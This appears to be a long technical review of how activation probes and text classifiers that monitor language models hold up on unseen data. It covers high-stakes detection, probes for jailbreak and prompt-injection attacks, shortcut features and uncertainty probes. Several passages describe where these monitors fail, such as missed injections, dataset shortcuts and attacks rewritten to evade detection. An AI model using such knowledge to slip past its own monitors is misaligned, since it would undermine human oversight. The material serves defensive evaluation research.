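A builder who used the four sources to choose between these two types of probe would pick attention for every model, gaining roughly 3 to 5 points on those sources but losing 0.4 to 2.1 points on the other two. The losses are small, and the three models' results aren't independent confirmations because they come from the same datasets. But we would expect this pattern if part of the attention probe's advantage were specific to the four sources. The large gap between the two groups of sources is a separate matter, because every type of probe did badly on Aya Redteaming.

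The development data may have helped more by ruling out bad designs. In McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, the probe that reads only the last token consistently did poorly on the outside datasets. Someone building a probe with only synthetic data, on which the best probes score above 0.99, might not have noticed this weakness.

### Prompted and fine-tuned language models as baselines

McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with prompted and fine-tuned language models used as monitors. They gave each prompted model the conversation and two possible verdicts, "high-stakes" and "low-stakes", and computed a score from the likelihoods of the two. They tried four prompt templates and again used the development splits to choose the best one for each model. To make the fine-tuned monitors, they replaced a model's output layer with a classifier and trained the whole model on the same synthetic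 data as the probes.

The probes beat all the one-billion-parameter models and the fine-tuned Gemma-12B. The fine-tuned Llama-8B and the prompted Gemma-27B and Llama-70B did better than the probes. The exact margins are uncertain because the paper gives two different mean AUROCs for the same prompted models. The prompted Llama-70B scores 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, both above the probe's 0.916. The prompted Llama-8B scores 0.877 and 0.916, so the probe either beats it or ties with it.

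McKenzie and colleagues report in a summary of the paper that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught about 43% of high-stakes conversations and prompted Llama-70B caught about 55%. They conclude that the probes shouldn't be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Half the test examples are high-stakes, so flags look more reliable on the test data than they would be in use. If 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, only 30% of the conversations the probe flagged would be high-stakes (0.43 / (0.43 + 0.99)), and 36% of those Llama-70B flagged.

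#### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison between a probe and another monitor gives both the same information about the target. Here the probes and fine-tuned models had the same training data, and the probes and prompted models both benefited from the development splits. The amount of tuning is harder to equalize. Changing one training setting for Gemma-12B raised its AUROC on ToolACE's development data from below 0.7 to about 0.9, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that its poor results elsewhere may reflect too little tuning. The probe's better performance against that model is therefore only weak evidence in the probe's favor.

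The underlying model matters as well. The main probe uses activations from a 70-billion-parameter model, while the largest fine-tuned baseline has 12 billion parameters. When McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-8B instead, its mean AUROC was 0.887. Among monitors built on Llama-8B, He and colleagues found that a fine-tuned classifier averaged 74.0 in log-space AUROC on the six datasets, compared with 69.7 for the attention probe and 66.5 for their own new probe.

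Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, made a much tighter comparison. They trained monitors to detect whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. They kept the model, the monitor's design and the labels the same and varied only the monitor's access to the original activations. In the controls, the model processed an altered version of the conversation, such as a paraphrase or the same text in a different chat format. Access to the original activations added at most 0.014 AUROC over the strongest control.

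In one set of results, monitors with that access scored 0.96 to 0.98, while an untrained baseline that simply asked the model scored 0.64 to 0.80. A study with only that baseline could easily have credited the whole difference to the original activations. These tests used new examples from the training datasets, so they don't measure transfer to new domains, but the same design would work with held-out domains.

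Researchers also use labelled target examples to set the threshold if they read the detection rate at 1% false alarms off each test dataset's own curve. MTS Dialog has only 43 low-stakes test examples, so a 1% limit allows no false alarms, and a single unusual conversation can determine the result. A fair test of monitors for unseen domains would fix every monitor's threshold on the same source data, then report the rates of false alarms and missed detections on the target.

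An 8-billion-parameter monitor needs about 16 billion operations per token, roughly a million times as many as the attention probe's 16,000. This comparison leaves out the computation that produces the probe's input activations, which is right if the operator already runs Llama-70B to answer users. An operator who uses another chat model would have to run Llama-70B just for the probe. Even if that run stopped at layer 31, it would take about three times as much computation as the 8-billion-parameter monitor.

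McKenzie and colleagues also compared combinations of monitors at equal compute, and Google DeepMind has studied such combinations for Gemini. The probe scores every conversation, and a language model rechecks the ones closest to the probe's median score. Rechecking 40% of conversations with the fine-tuned Llama-8B worked as well as using it on all of them. But the uncertain cases are near the median only because half of the test examples are high-stakes. If 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, the median conversation would be plainly harmless, and rechecking conversations near it would waste most of the language model's compute. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend this exact rule for deployment.

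### One labeller and no borderline cases

GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test data. If it tends to rate any mention of surgery as high-stakes, for example, the probe can learn to do the same and score higher on the medical datasets. The fine-tuned models share this advantage, but the prompted models don't, except through the choice of template. Prompted Llama-70B's lead over the probe is therefore more impressive than it looks.

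McKenzie and colleagues reply with a manual check. They rated 20 examples from each test dataset, with two people rating each example. A person agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of examples on average, while two people agreed with each other on 77.6%. These figures are close to what we would see if GPT-4o always gave the consensus answer and each person independently departed from it 13.3% of the time. Two people would then agree on

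0.867² + 0.133² = 0.77

or 77% of examples. The check therefore gives real support to the labels, although the raters were the researchers themselves and the sample was small. Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, at 75% with GPT-4o and 58% between people. On Mental Health, people agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time, so bad labels are an unlikely reason for the probes' failure there.

The missing borderline cases are a bigger concern. GPT-4o rated each conversation's stakes from 1 to 10, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded conversations rated 4 to 7 and those GPT-4o rated with low confidence. The test datasets therefore contain only clear cases, but a deployed monitor also has to score borderline ones.

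A made-up example shows how much removing borderline cases can matter. Suppose a probe's score equals the stakes rating plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. If all low-stakes examples are rated 2 and all high-stakes examples 9, the AUROC is 0.95 and the probe detects 50% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false alarm rate. Now suppose half of each class is borderline, rated 4.5 in the low-stakes class and 6.5 in the high-stakes class. The same probe's AUROC falls to 0.84 and its detection rate to about 18%. Removing borderline cases helps the baselines too, so it affects absolute scores more than the ranking of monitors.

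McKenzie and colleagues also tried to remove shortcuts. Their first synthetic messages relied too much on telltale words, so they trained a classifier on word counts and removed messages dominated by the words it depended on most, such as "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "whiskers" for low stakes. They report that such a classifier is 88.9% accurate on the training data. If that figure describes the filtered data, word counts still predict most of the labels. Their test on the outside datasets is stronger evidence that the attention probe doesn't rely only on this shortcut, because a word-frequency classifier did much worse there than the probe. The probe must therefore use more than word frequencies, though its false alarm on the "emergency exit" message shows that single words still affect it.

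### Training on a few examples from the target

McKenzie and colleagues also took probes trained on synthetic data and trained them further on labelled development examples. With 32 examples, mean AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94, and with 256 it passed 0.97, which they note is better than any of their baselines. They could run this experiment only on the four sources with development splits.

A probe's score after training on labelled examples from the target is evidence of adaptation, so only the 0.91 is evidence of how the probe performs on sources without labels. The comparison with the baselines also becomes unequal, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, because they didn't fine-tune any language model on the same examples.

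Adaptation is still a good choice when labels are available, but finding 32 examples can take a lot of work. Half of the 32 were high-stakes, and if one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, an operator has to check about 16,000 random conversations to find 16. Checking only conversations with high probe scores would be faster, but it would leave out the cases that the probe misses.

#### How much synthetic data a probe needs

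Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained high-stakes probes on Gemma-3-27B with between 10 and 590 synthetic examples from each of four language models. With 80 examples, mean AUROC ranged from 0.911 to 0.925, depending on which model wrote the examples. With 590, it ranged from 0.926 to 0.948. Someone building a probe may therefore need far fewer than 8,000 examples.

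However, the prompts behind these figures described each of the four test sources. When the prompts gave only the concept and an example, 590 examples led to AUROCs between 0.842 and 0.900, so describing the sources raised AUROC by between 0.03 and 0.11. The descriptions required no target labels, but both sets of results depended partly on labels, because Checkervarty decided when to stop training by scoring each probe on McKenzie and colleagues' development examples. The study leaves out Mental Health and Aya Redteaming, so it has no high-stakes test on a fully unseen source.

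Checkervarty also trained probes on real examples from one source and tested them on the others. The median AUROC was 0.87 for high-stakes conversations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The high-stakes probes transferred best, so their success is weak evidence that probes for other concepts will transfer as well.

#### Training with very few positive examples

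Developers may not have even 16 positive examples of a rare behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with 1 to 10 positives and either equally few negatives or hundreds more. The extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam emails and 0.055 on a test of honesty. These averages cover only the five types of probe with the highest AUROC, so they probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. However, Tyagi and Heimersheim chose the settings for their main results without a validation set, since someone with three positives can't spare any for tuning.

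Both gains were measured on new examples from the training dataset. For spam probes tested on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the detection rate at 1% false alarms by 3 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positives, they lowered AUROC by 0.011 and the detection rate by 6 points. Extra negatives from the source domain can therefore make a probe better in that domain but worse at catching positives in a new one.

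## Prompt-attack probes tested with whole datasets held out

Prompt attacks are inputs written to make a language model do something it should refuse or ignore. They include jailbreaks, plain requests for harmful content, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that the model processes, such as an email or a web page. Researchers have published many datasets of such attacks, so probe builders can hold out far more domains than they can for deception.

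Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets; 47% of the prompts are attacks. The harmless prompts include questions, instructions and Enron emails. Fomin merged two datasets of attempts to extract a password because they share a system prompt, which left 17 datasets to hold out. The main probe is a logistic regression on activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B (layer 31), at the final token of the user's message.

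Fomin evaluated the probe in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation splits all the prompts at random into fifths, trains on four and tests on the other, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. The second method trains on 16 datasets and tests on the 17th, which is DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out test with datasets as the domains.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, datasets held out | Reported gap, points |
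|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUROCs in the last row imply a gap of about 16.9 points, slightly more than the paper reports. On Llama, the share of incorrectly ranked pairs rises from 0.4% to 8.8%.

The probe's AUROC was 0.997 on the official test splits of six of the datasets. These splits didn't reveal the problem because their examples come from the same sources as the training data. On Mosscap, the larger password dataset, accuracy fell from 99.5% on the official test split to 79.4% when the whole dataset was held out. On SafeGuard, a mixture of attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

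### How recognizing a dataset gives away the label

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks, and five contain only harmless prompts. These 11 datasets supply 61% of the prompts, and a classifier can label those prompts correctly by recognizing which dataset they came from, without detecting attacks.

Fomin's dataset sizes are enough to calculate how well this shortcut alone could perform. A classifier that identified each prompt's dataset perfectly, using only the share of attacks in that dataset as its score, would have an AUROC of 0.97. If it predicted the more common label in each dataset, it would be right about 90% of the time. The cross-validated AUROC of 0.996 should therefore be compared with 0.97 rather than with the chance level of 0.5.

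A logistic regression trained to predict a prompt's dataset from real activations was 89.1% accurate at the layer the attack probe uses, compared with 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. The attack probe could therefore use information about the dataset, but the test doesn't establish how much it does.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, so an example's dataset determined its label. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same two datasets. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the probes caught only 15% to 42% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 8% to 29% of those in HarmBench, neither of which was used in training. Fomin's probe, trained on far more varied data, caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench.

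Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified only 9% to 25% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased the AdvBench and HarmBench rewrites to change their structure, accuracy rose to 96% and 98%. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests in these datasets are phrased. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate within a pair of datasets, so a high score within a pair is weak evidence that a probe has learned more than wording.

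Single-class datasets don't account for the whole gap in Fomin's study. On five datasets that contain both classes, accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the dataset was held out than under cross-validation. That figure excludes BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, tables and code, because 95% of its prompts are attacks. Fomin reports a gap of 41.1 points with BIPIA included. If that average is weighted by dataset size, it can't be for the main probe, because accuracy on BIPIA would have to drop by about 91 points, and the main probe was still 63.1% accurate there.

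The 12.5 points also don't rule out an effect of single-class datasets, because the classifiers tested on mixed datasets were still trained on single-class ones. Retraining only on mixed datasets would measure that effect directly.

### Coefficient retention

To find individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as roleplay or mentions of explosives. The SAE for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, and an average of 47 are active per token.

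Fomin trained a logistic regression on these features, then retrained it with each dataset removed in turn. The retention of feature j is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

where wⱼ is the feature's weight with all datasets included and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i. If a feature's weight is 2.0 in the full classifier, 1.8 without one dataset and 0.06 without another, its retention is 0.03. One of the features in the study does fall to 3% of its full weight when a single dataset is removed.

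Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama are shortcuts, as are 22 of 50 on Gemma. The Llama count falls to 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 28 with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts are active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts, so they would look useful to someone who checked only how often they are active.

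Low retention can also have a harmless cause. If only one dataset contains a particular attack technique, a feature that correctly detects the technique will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. If two features carry the same information, weight can also shift between them from one fit to the next.

Removing all 14 shortcuts only changed mean AUROC on the mixed-class datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, though one dataset gained 2.8 points and another lost 2.4. Fomin suggests that other features compensate, and explicitly doesn't claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. Retention is therefore useful for deciding which features to distrust when explaining a probe's output, but it hasn't explained the drop on new datasets.

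### Layers chosen on the held-out datasets

For the comparison between models, Fomin chose each model's layer and token position by accuracy on the held-out datasets. This is oracle selection.

Fomin's results for seven combinations of layer and position on Llama allow an estimate of how much choosing the combination on the test datasets raises the reported accuracy. The best combination, layer 27 at the end of the user's message, averaged 82.3%. A rough version of nested selection picks the combination for each dataset using only the scores on the other 16. This still selects layer 27 for every dataset except LLMail, a collection of injections in emails. For LLMail, it selects layer 31 at the last token of the prompt, where accuracy is 29.1% instead of 84.0%. This one change lowers the overall average from 82.3% to 77.1%.

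The calculation is approximate because the classifiers scored on the other 16 datasets had LLMail in their training data. A full nested test would retrain them without it. Still, the calculation shows that one large dataset can account for most of the benefit of using the test data to choose a layer.

This problem is less likely to affect the 0.912 for Llama. Fomin describes layer 31 at the end of the user's message as a default taken from earlier work, and kept it although layer 27 did slightly better. For the other models, selection probably raised the held-out scores but had little effect on the cross-validated scores, which were already above 0.99, so the true gaps are likely larger than reported. This strengthens Fomin's main conclusion, but the held-out scores for those models probably overestimate performance on an unseen dataset.

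### Pooled scores and scores for each dataset

A dataset with only one class has no AUROC, because AUROC compares the scores of examples from two classes. Fomin therefore pooled the held-out scores from all 17 datasets and calculated one AUROC. But a different classifier scored each dataset, and the classifiers' scores may not be on the same scale.

Suppose one classifier gives its held-out harmless prompt a score of 1 and its attack a score of 3, while another gives its own pair 4 and 6. Each ranks its pair correctly, so both have an AUROC of 1. Pooling the scores lowers the AUROC to 0.75, because the first attack scores below the second harmless prompt. Pooling has little effect under cross-validation, because the five classifiers have nearly the same training data. Part of the 8.4-point gap could therefore come from differences in scale between classifiers.

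David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, report both mean and pooled AUROC, and the best probe depends on which is used. They held out each of 29 datasets in turn, with 168,440 prompts in total, and tested five types of probe on Llama-3.1-8B. Only seven datasets had both classes. On those seven, an attention probe had the best mean AUROC, 0.918, but only the third-best pooled AUROC, 0.810. A small neural network applied to every token had a mean AUROC of 0.844 and a pooled AUROC of 0.747.

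In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) compute an AUROC for each attack-only dataset by ranking its attacks against one shared pool of harmless prompts. They warn that differences in scale between classifiers still affect the absolute values, so the method is better for comparing probes than for estimating performance. A builder could avoid this problem by holding out one attack dataset and one harmless dataset together and scoring both with the same classifier. Fomin's six attack-only and five harmless-only datasets would give 30 such pairs.

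#### Variation between held-out datasets

In David and colleagues' study, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, depending on the type of probe. They contrast this with 0.01 under cross-validation. But the 0.01 is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of an AUROC of 99.80%, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Random folds also vary little because each contains a similar mixture of all the datasets. The accuracy on each dataset under cross-validation would be a better comparison.

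The variation is still striking. These are accuracies in percent for three of the five probes, including one that uses the highest-scoring tokens:

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Linear | Attention | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.5 | 96.2 | 94.5 |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool output | 100.0 | 56.1 | 6.6 |
| xLAM | Harmless tool use | 7.3 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
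| APIGen-MT | Harmless tool use over several turns | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The linear probe's perfect score on InjecAgent looks less impressive given its 93% false-alarm rate on xLAM. A probe that flagged every conversation involving tools would have 100% accuracy on InjecAgent and 0% on xLAM. The two scores come from different classifiers, so they don't prove that the probe did this, but a score on an attack-only dataset can't rule it out.

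Results for the same dataset also vary between studies. When OpenOrca, a set of harmless instructions, was held out, Fomin's linear probe was 98.0% accurate on it and David and colleagues' was 60.9% accurate. Both probes read layer 31 of the same model at the end of the user's message. The studies used different training datasets and fitted their probes differently, and either difference could explain the gap.

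### New datasets and new kinds of attack

Holding out one dataset usually leaves others with the same kind of attack in the training set. For example, when HarmBench is held out, the classifier still trains on AdvBench, which also consists of harmful requests. The test therefore supports only the claim that the classifier generalizes to new datasets of familiar attacks. To test whether it generalizes to a new kind of attack, researchers would have to hold out every dataset that contains that kind.

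Fomin also tested holding out whole categories, which lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and pooled AUROC by 2.8 points compared with holding out single datasets. Accuracy fell most on harmful requests, from 71.1% to 44.6%. It fell from 94.2% to 90.5% on harmless prompts, and by about a point or less on jailbreaks and on indirect injections, which are planted in emails, documents or tool output.

Average accuracy on indirect injections changed little, but it rose on some datasets and fell on others. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were also removed from training. If Fomin weighted the category average by dataset size, accuracy on those two must have fallen by about 7 points. Adding training data of the same nominal type can therefore make a probe less accurate on a particular dataset.

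Neither way of holding out data measures resistance to a deliberate adversary, who can keep rewriting an attack until the probe misses it.

#### Near-duplicates

Prompts can also appear in more than one dataset. Fomin compared texts and activations and found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates of prompts in another dataset. All the duplicates were shared between datasets that contain only harmless prompts.

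Holding out whole datasets doesn't eliminate this leak, contrary to Fomin's conclusion, because a prompt that appears in two harmless datasets stays in training when only one of them is held out. Scores on those datasets may therefore be too high, and removing the duplicates would probably widen the gap, as Fomin also expects. The audit found no exact copies of attacks across datasets, so exact copies don't affect the attack datasets.

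Shared templates cause a similar problem even without exact copies. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), which tests a detector that reads text instead of activations, reports 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% when three types of attack were withheld from training. In the random split, 70.1% of test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. The two tests also contain different attacks, so shared openings may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

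*Gate AI* (2026) describes a check that groups near-duplicates and prompts derived from the same original, then keeps each group in one fold. A builder who holds out whole datasets can do the equivalent by deleting any training prompt that closely matches a held-out prompt.

### Raw activations, sparse features and neural networks

Fomin compared three classifiers on Llama with whole datasets held out: logistic regression on raw activations, logistic regression on SAE features, and a small neural network on raw activations.

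| Classifier | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy, all prompts | Mean accuracy per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, raw activations | 0.912 | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Logistic regression, SAE features | 0.838 | 74.5% | 76.4% |
| Small neural network | 0.841 | 80.1% | 79.7% |

The simplest classifier did best on all three measures. It beat the neural network by 7.1 points of pooled AUROC but only 1.7 points of accuracy. David and colleagues' results suggest that inconsistent score scales could explain part of why the lead is larger in AUROC. BIPIA alone accounts for about 5 points of the 7-point accuracy gap between raw activations and SAE features.

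On Gemma-3-27B the order reversed, with 76.2% accuracy for SAE features and 68.3% for raw activations. The best type of probe for one language model may therefore not be the best for another. If Gemma's AUROC of 0.920 comes from the same raw probe, that probe ranked prompts slightly better than Llama's but was 13.5 points less accurate at a threshold of 0.5. Its ranking would then have transferred to new datasets much better than its threshold.

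In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence for using simple probes as baselines. They compared SAE probes with five baseline methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, on 113 classification datasets. For each dataset, they selected a method on validation data, then scored it on test data. SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. The comparison slightly favoured the baselines because it used the layer where they did best.

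The SAE probes' win rate depended heavily on which tokens the baselines could read. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use every token in the prompt, on a sample of 60 datasets, the win rate rose to 19.6% against baselines that read only the last token. It fell by more than half, to 8.7%, when the baselines could also use every token.

On eight datasets with deliberate shifts, such as a change of language, logistic regression on raw activations often generalized better than an SAE probe. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. A feature with a clear meaning can still depend on the format or language of its training data.

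### Text classifiers at matched false-alarm rates

Fomin also compared the probe with three monitors that read only text. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 are Meta's released classifiers, and the third monitor is Llama-3.1-8B prompted to judge whether an input is safe. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the monitor's false-alarm rate on harmless-only datasets. Each cell gives the monitor's detection rate first and the probe's second, in percent:

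| Monitor compared with the probe | False alarms | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4 | 36.7 / 45.8 | 48.5 / 20.4 | 37.3 / 20.5 | 100.0 / 11.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0 | 97.4 / 63.9 | 28.9 / 55.6 | 27.4 / 60.4 | 15.2 / 54.1 |
| Llama as judge | 4.4 | 85.8 / 67.0 | 60.0 / 62.7 | 7.1 / 64.9 | 31.8 / 63.4 |

In Fomin's table, Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many indirect injections as the probe at matched false-alarm rates. The probe has a large lead over the other two detectors. These results contradict Fomin's summary, in which the probe leads all three.

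The probe's lead over the judge depends on the judge's prompt. With the basic prompt, the judge caught 11.0% of indirect injections in a smaller test. With three examples in the prompt, it caught 46.0% at a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. The probe caught 68.2% at a rate of 3.4%, which reduces its lead to 22 points from 58.

With its threshold set to match the judge's false-alarm rate, the probe also caught 94.5% of InjecAgent's attacks. None of the harmless-only datasets contains tool calls, so that false-alarm rate doesn't measure how often the probe would flag harmless tool use. At the default threshold, the probe flagged 17.4% of Enron's emails but 0.4% of Dolly's instructions, and Enron produced 63% of all false alarms on the harmless-only datasets. Fomin set the matched thresholds on these same held-out datasets, which a builder couldn't do before seeing the target data.

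The released text classifiers may have an advantage of their own, because their developers may have trained them on some of the datasets that Fomin held out from the probe. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The text classifier PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of AI agents that use tools. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. These included none of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test, but the test attacks came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document.

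Across fifteen released detectors, the rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo had a correlation of 0.01, so choosing a detector for AgentDojo by its BIPIA score would have been no better than choosing at random. To compare a probe fairly with a text classifier, the builder should train both on the same 16 datasets and test both on the 17th.

### Domain-generalization fixes

Fomin tried seven ways to make the classifier depend less on a prompt's source. The changes below are in held-out accuracy. The first six were tested on Llama and the last on Gemma.

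| Fix | Change, points |
|---|---|
| Training features to defeat a dataset classifier | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving each dataset equal total weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same reweighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing the two classes | 0.0 |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None came close to closing the gap, much as no algorithm in DomainBed clearly beat plain training. Fomin didn't tune them exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

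Leakage also affects the estimated gain from removing shortcut features. Retention compares weights with and without each dataset, so labels from every held-out dataset were used to identify the 22 features. A nested version would identify them again for each test, using only the 16 training datasets. The fix achieved little even with this advantage, so the leak doesn't weaken the negative conclusion.

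Removing the 16 dataset directions raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed the average by only 0.02 points. Fomin infers that the dataset directions partly overlap with those that identify attacks, so removing the dataset directions also damages the attack directions. Random directions are a weak control because most of them carry little of the variation in the activations. Removing other directions with as much variation as the dataset directions would be a stronger test.

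David and Fomin later had more success when they followed the user's message with an instruction to classify it as malicious or benign, and trained the probe on the activations at the end of that instruction. Mean AUROC on nine held-out attack datasets rose by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. Asking for the meaningless labels A and B worked almost as well on Llama, with a gain of 3.6 points.

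At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the instruction naming the real classes raised the detection rate on Llama by 19.6 points, while the one using meaningless labels lowered it by 8.4. David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the gap between cross-validation and held-out datasets. They also found that the best instruction depended on the type of probe.

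## Uncertainty probes under increasing shift, against a baseline that needs no training

An uncertainty probe reads a language model's activations and predicts whether the answer the model just gave is correct. Correctness is close to truth, but it differs from honesty. A model that gives the wrong year for a battle because it learned the wrong year is mistaken but not lying, so an uncertainty probe should flag the answer and a deception probe shouldn't. Operators can use uncertainty scores to decide when to withhold an answer or pass it to a person, as Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) explain in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*.

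Uncertainty probes also have a baseline that needs no training, the probability the model gave its answer. In *Hidden Failures in Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used their ProbeDrift framework to train more than 2,000 probes and compare them with this baseline at five distances from the training data.

### Five training sets for each test dataset

ProbeDrift has six test datasets. Answers average about two words in SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and CoQA (questions about a passage). They average about 38 words in PubMedQA (biomedical questions) and two news summarization datasets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. For each test dataset, Stacey and colleagues trained probes on five different sets. These are the sets when SciQ is the test dataset:

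| Setting | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Same dataset | 1,800 from SciQ |
| Leave-one-out | 200 from each of nine other datasets, six of questions and three of summaries |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 from MedQUAD, a set of medical questions |
| Several datasets, different task | 600 from each of three summarization datasets |
| One dataset, different task | 1,800 from SamSum, a set of dialogue summaries |

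The total is always 1,800, so a probe can't do worse in one setting just because it had less data. But as Stacey and colleagues acknowledge, the settings differ in the variety of the data, the length of answers and the difficulty of the task, as well as in distance.

### The prediction-rejection ratio

Suppose an operator discards the answers with the highest uncertainty scores. If the scores are good, the average quality of the remaining answers rises as the operator discards more. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) defines the rejection curve as this average quality at each rejection rate. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) compares the area A under the probe's curve with the areas for two other ways of discarding answers:

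PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

The oracle discards the worst answers first. A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 matches chance, and a negative value means the probe tends to discard good answers before bad ones.

For example, suppose a probe ranks four answers from most to least certain, and they are correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Discarding zero, one, two or three answers, starting with the least certain, leaves accuracies of 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00, which average 0.667. The oracle's accuracies would be 0.50, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.00, which average 0.792, and random rejection averages 0.500. The PRR is therefore 0.167/0.292, or 0.57. The same ranking has an AUROC of 0.75, so the two measures aren't on the same scale. Unlike AUROC, PRR can be used with partly correct answers, but neither measure tests a threshold.

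### One probe at five distances

The most robust probe that Stacey and colleagues tested is also one of the simplest. It averages the middle layer's activations over the answer's tokens and feeds the result to a small neural network, a design that goes back to Azaria and Mitchell.

The baseline multiplies together the probabilities that the model gave to each token of its answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the uncertainty is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. These are the PRRs for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three test datasets in each column:

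| Setting | Llama, short answers | Gemma, short answers | Llama, long answers | Gemma, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sequence probability, every setting | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

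On Llama's short answers, the probe beats the baseline by 0.06 when it is trained on the test dataset's own training examples. It trails by 0.11 in the leave-one-out setting and by 0.22 to 0.31 in the other three. On Gemma it trails in every setting. If a paper reported only the probe's scores on Llama, it would be fair to claim that the probe works on unseen tasks, since 0.32 is well above chance, but an operator would do better using the baseline.

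The baseline scores 0.57 in every setting because it has no weights to fit to the training data. Its score still varies between test datasets, from 0.45 on CoQA to 0.69 on TriviaQA.

The probe's scores don't fall steadily from one setting to the next. Its lowest average, 0.26, comes from training on MedQUAD, which is nominally the same task as the test sets. That average is low largely because the probe's PRR is 0.03 on CoQA, compared with 0.27 on SciQ and 0.46 on TriviaQA. Probes trained on summaries scored 0.33 on CoQA, perhaps because summarization and CoQA both give the model a passage to read. A task's name is therefore a poor guide to how far a domain is from the training data.

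The main results come from one random seed per probe. When Stacey and colleagues averaged five seeds on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA, the Llama probe's leave-one-out score fell from 0.36 to 0.31, and its score after training on a different task fell from 0.30 to 0.22. An unlucky seed is therefore unlikely to explain the shortfall against the baseline.

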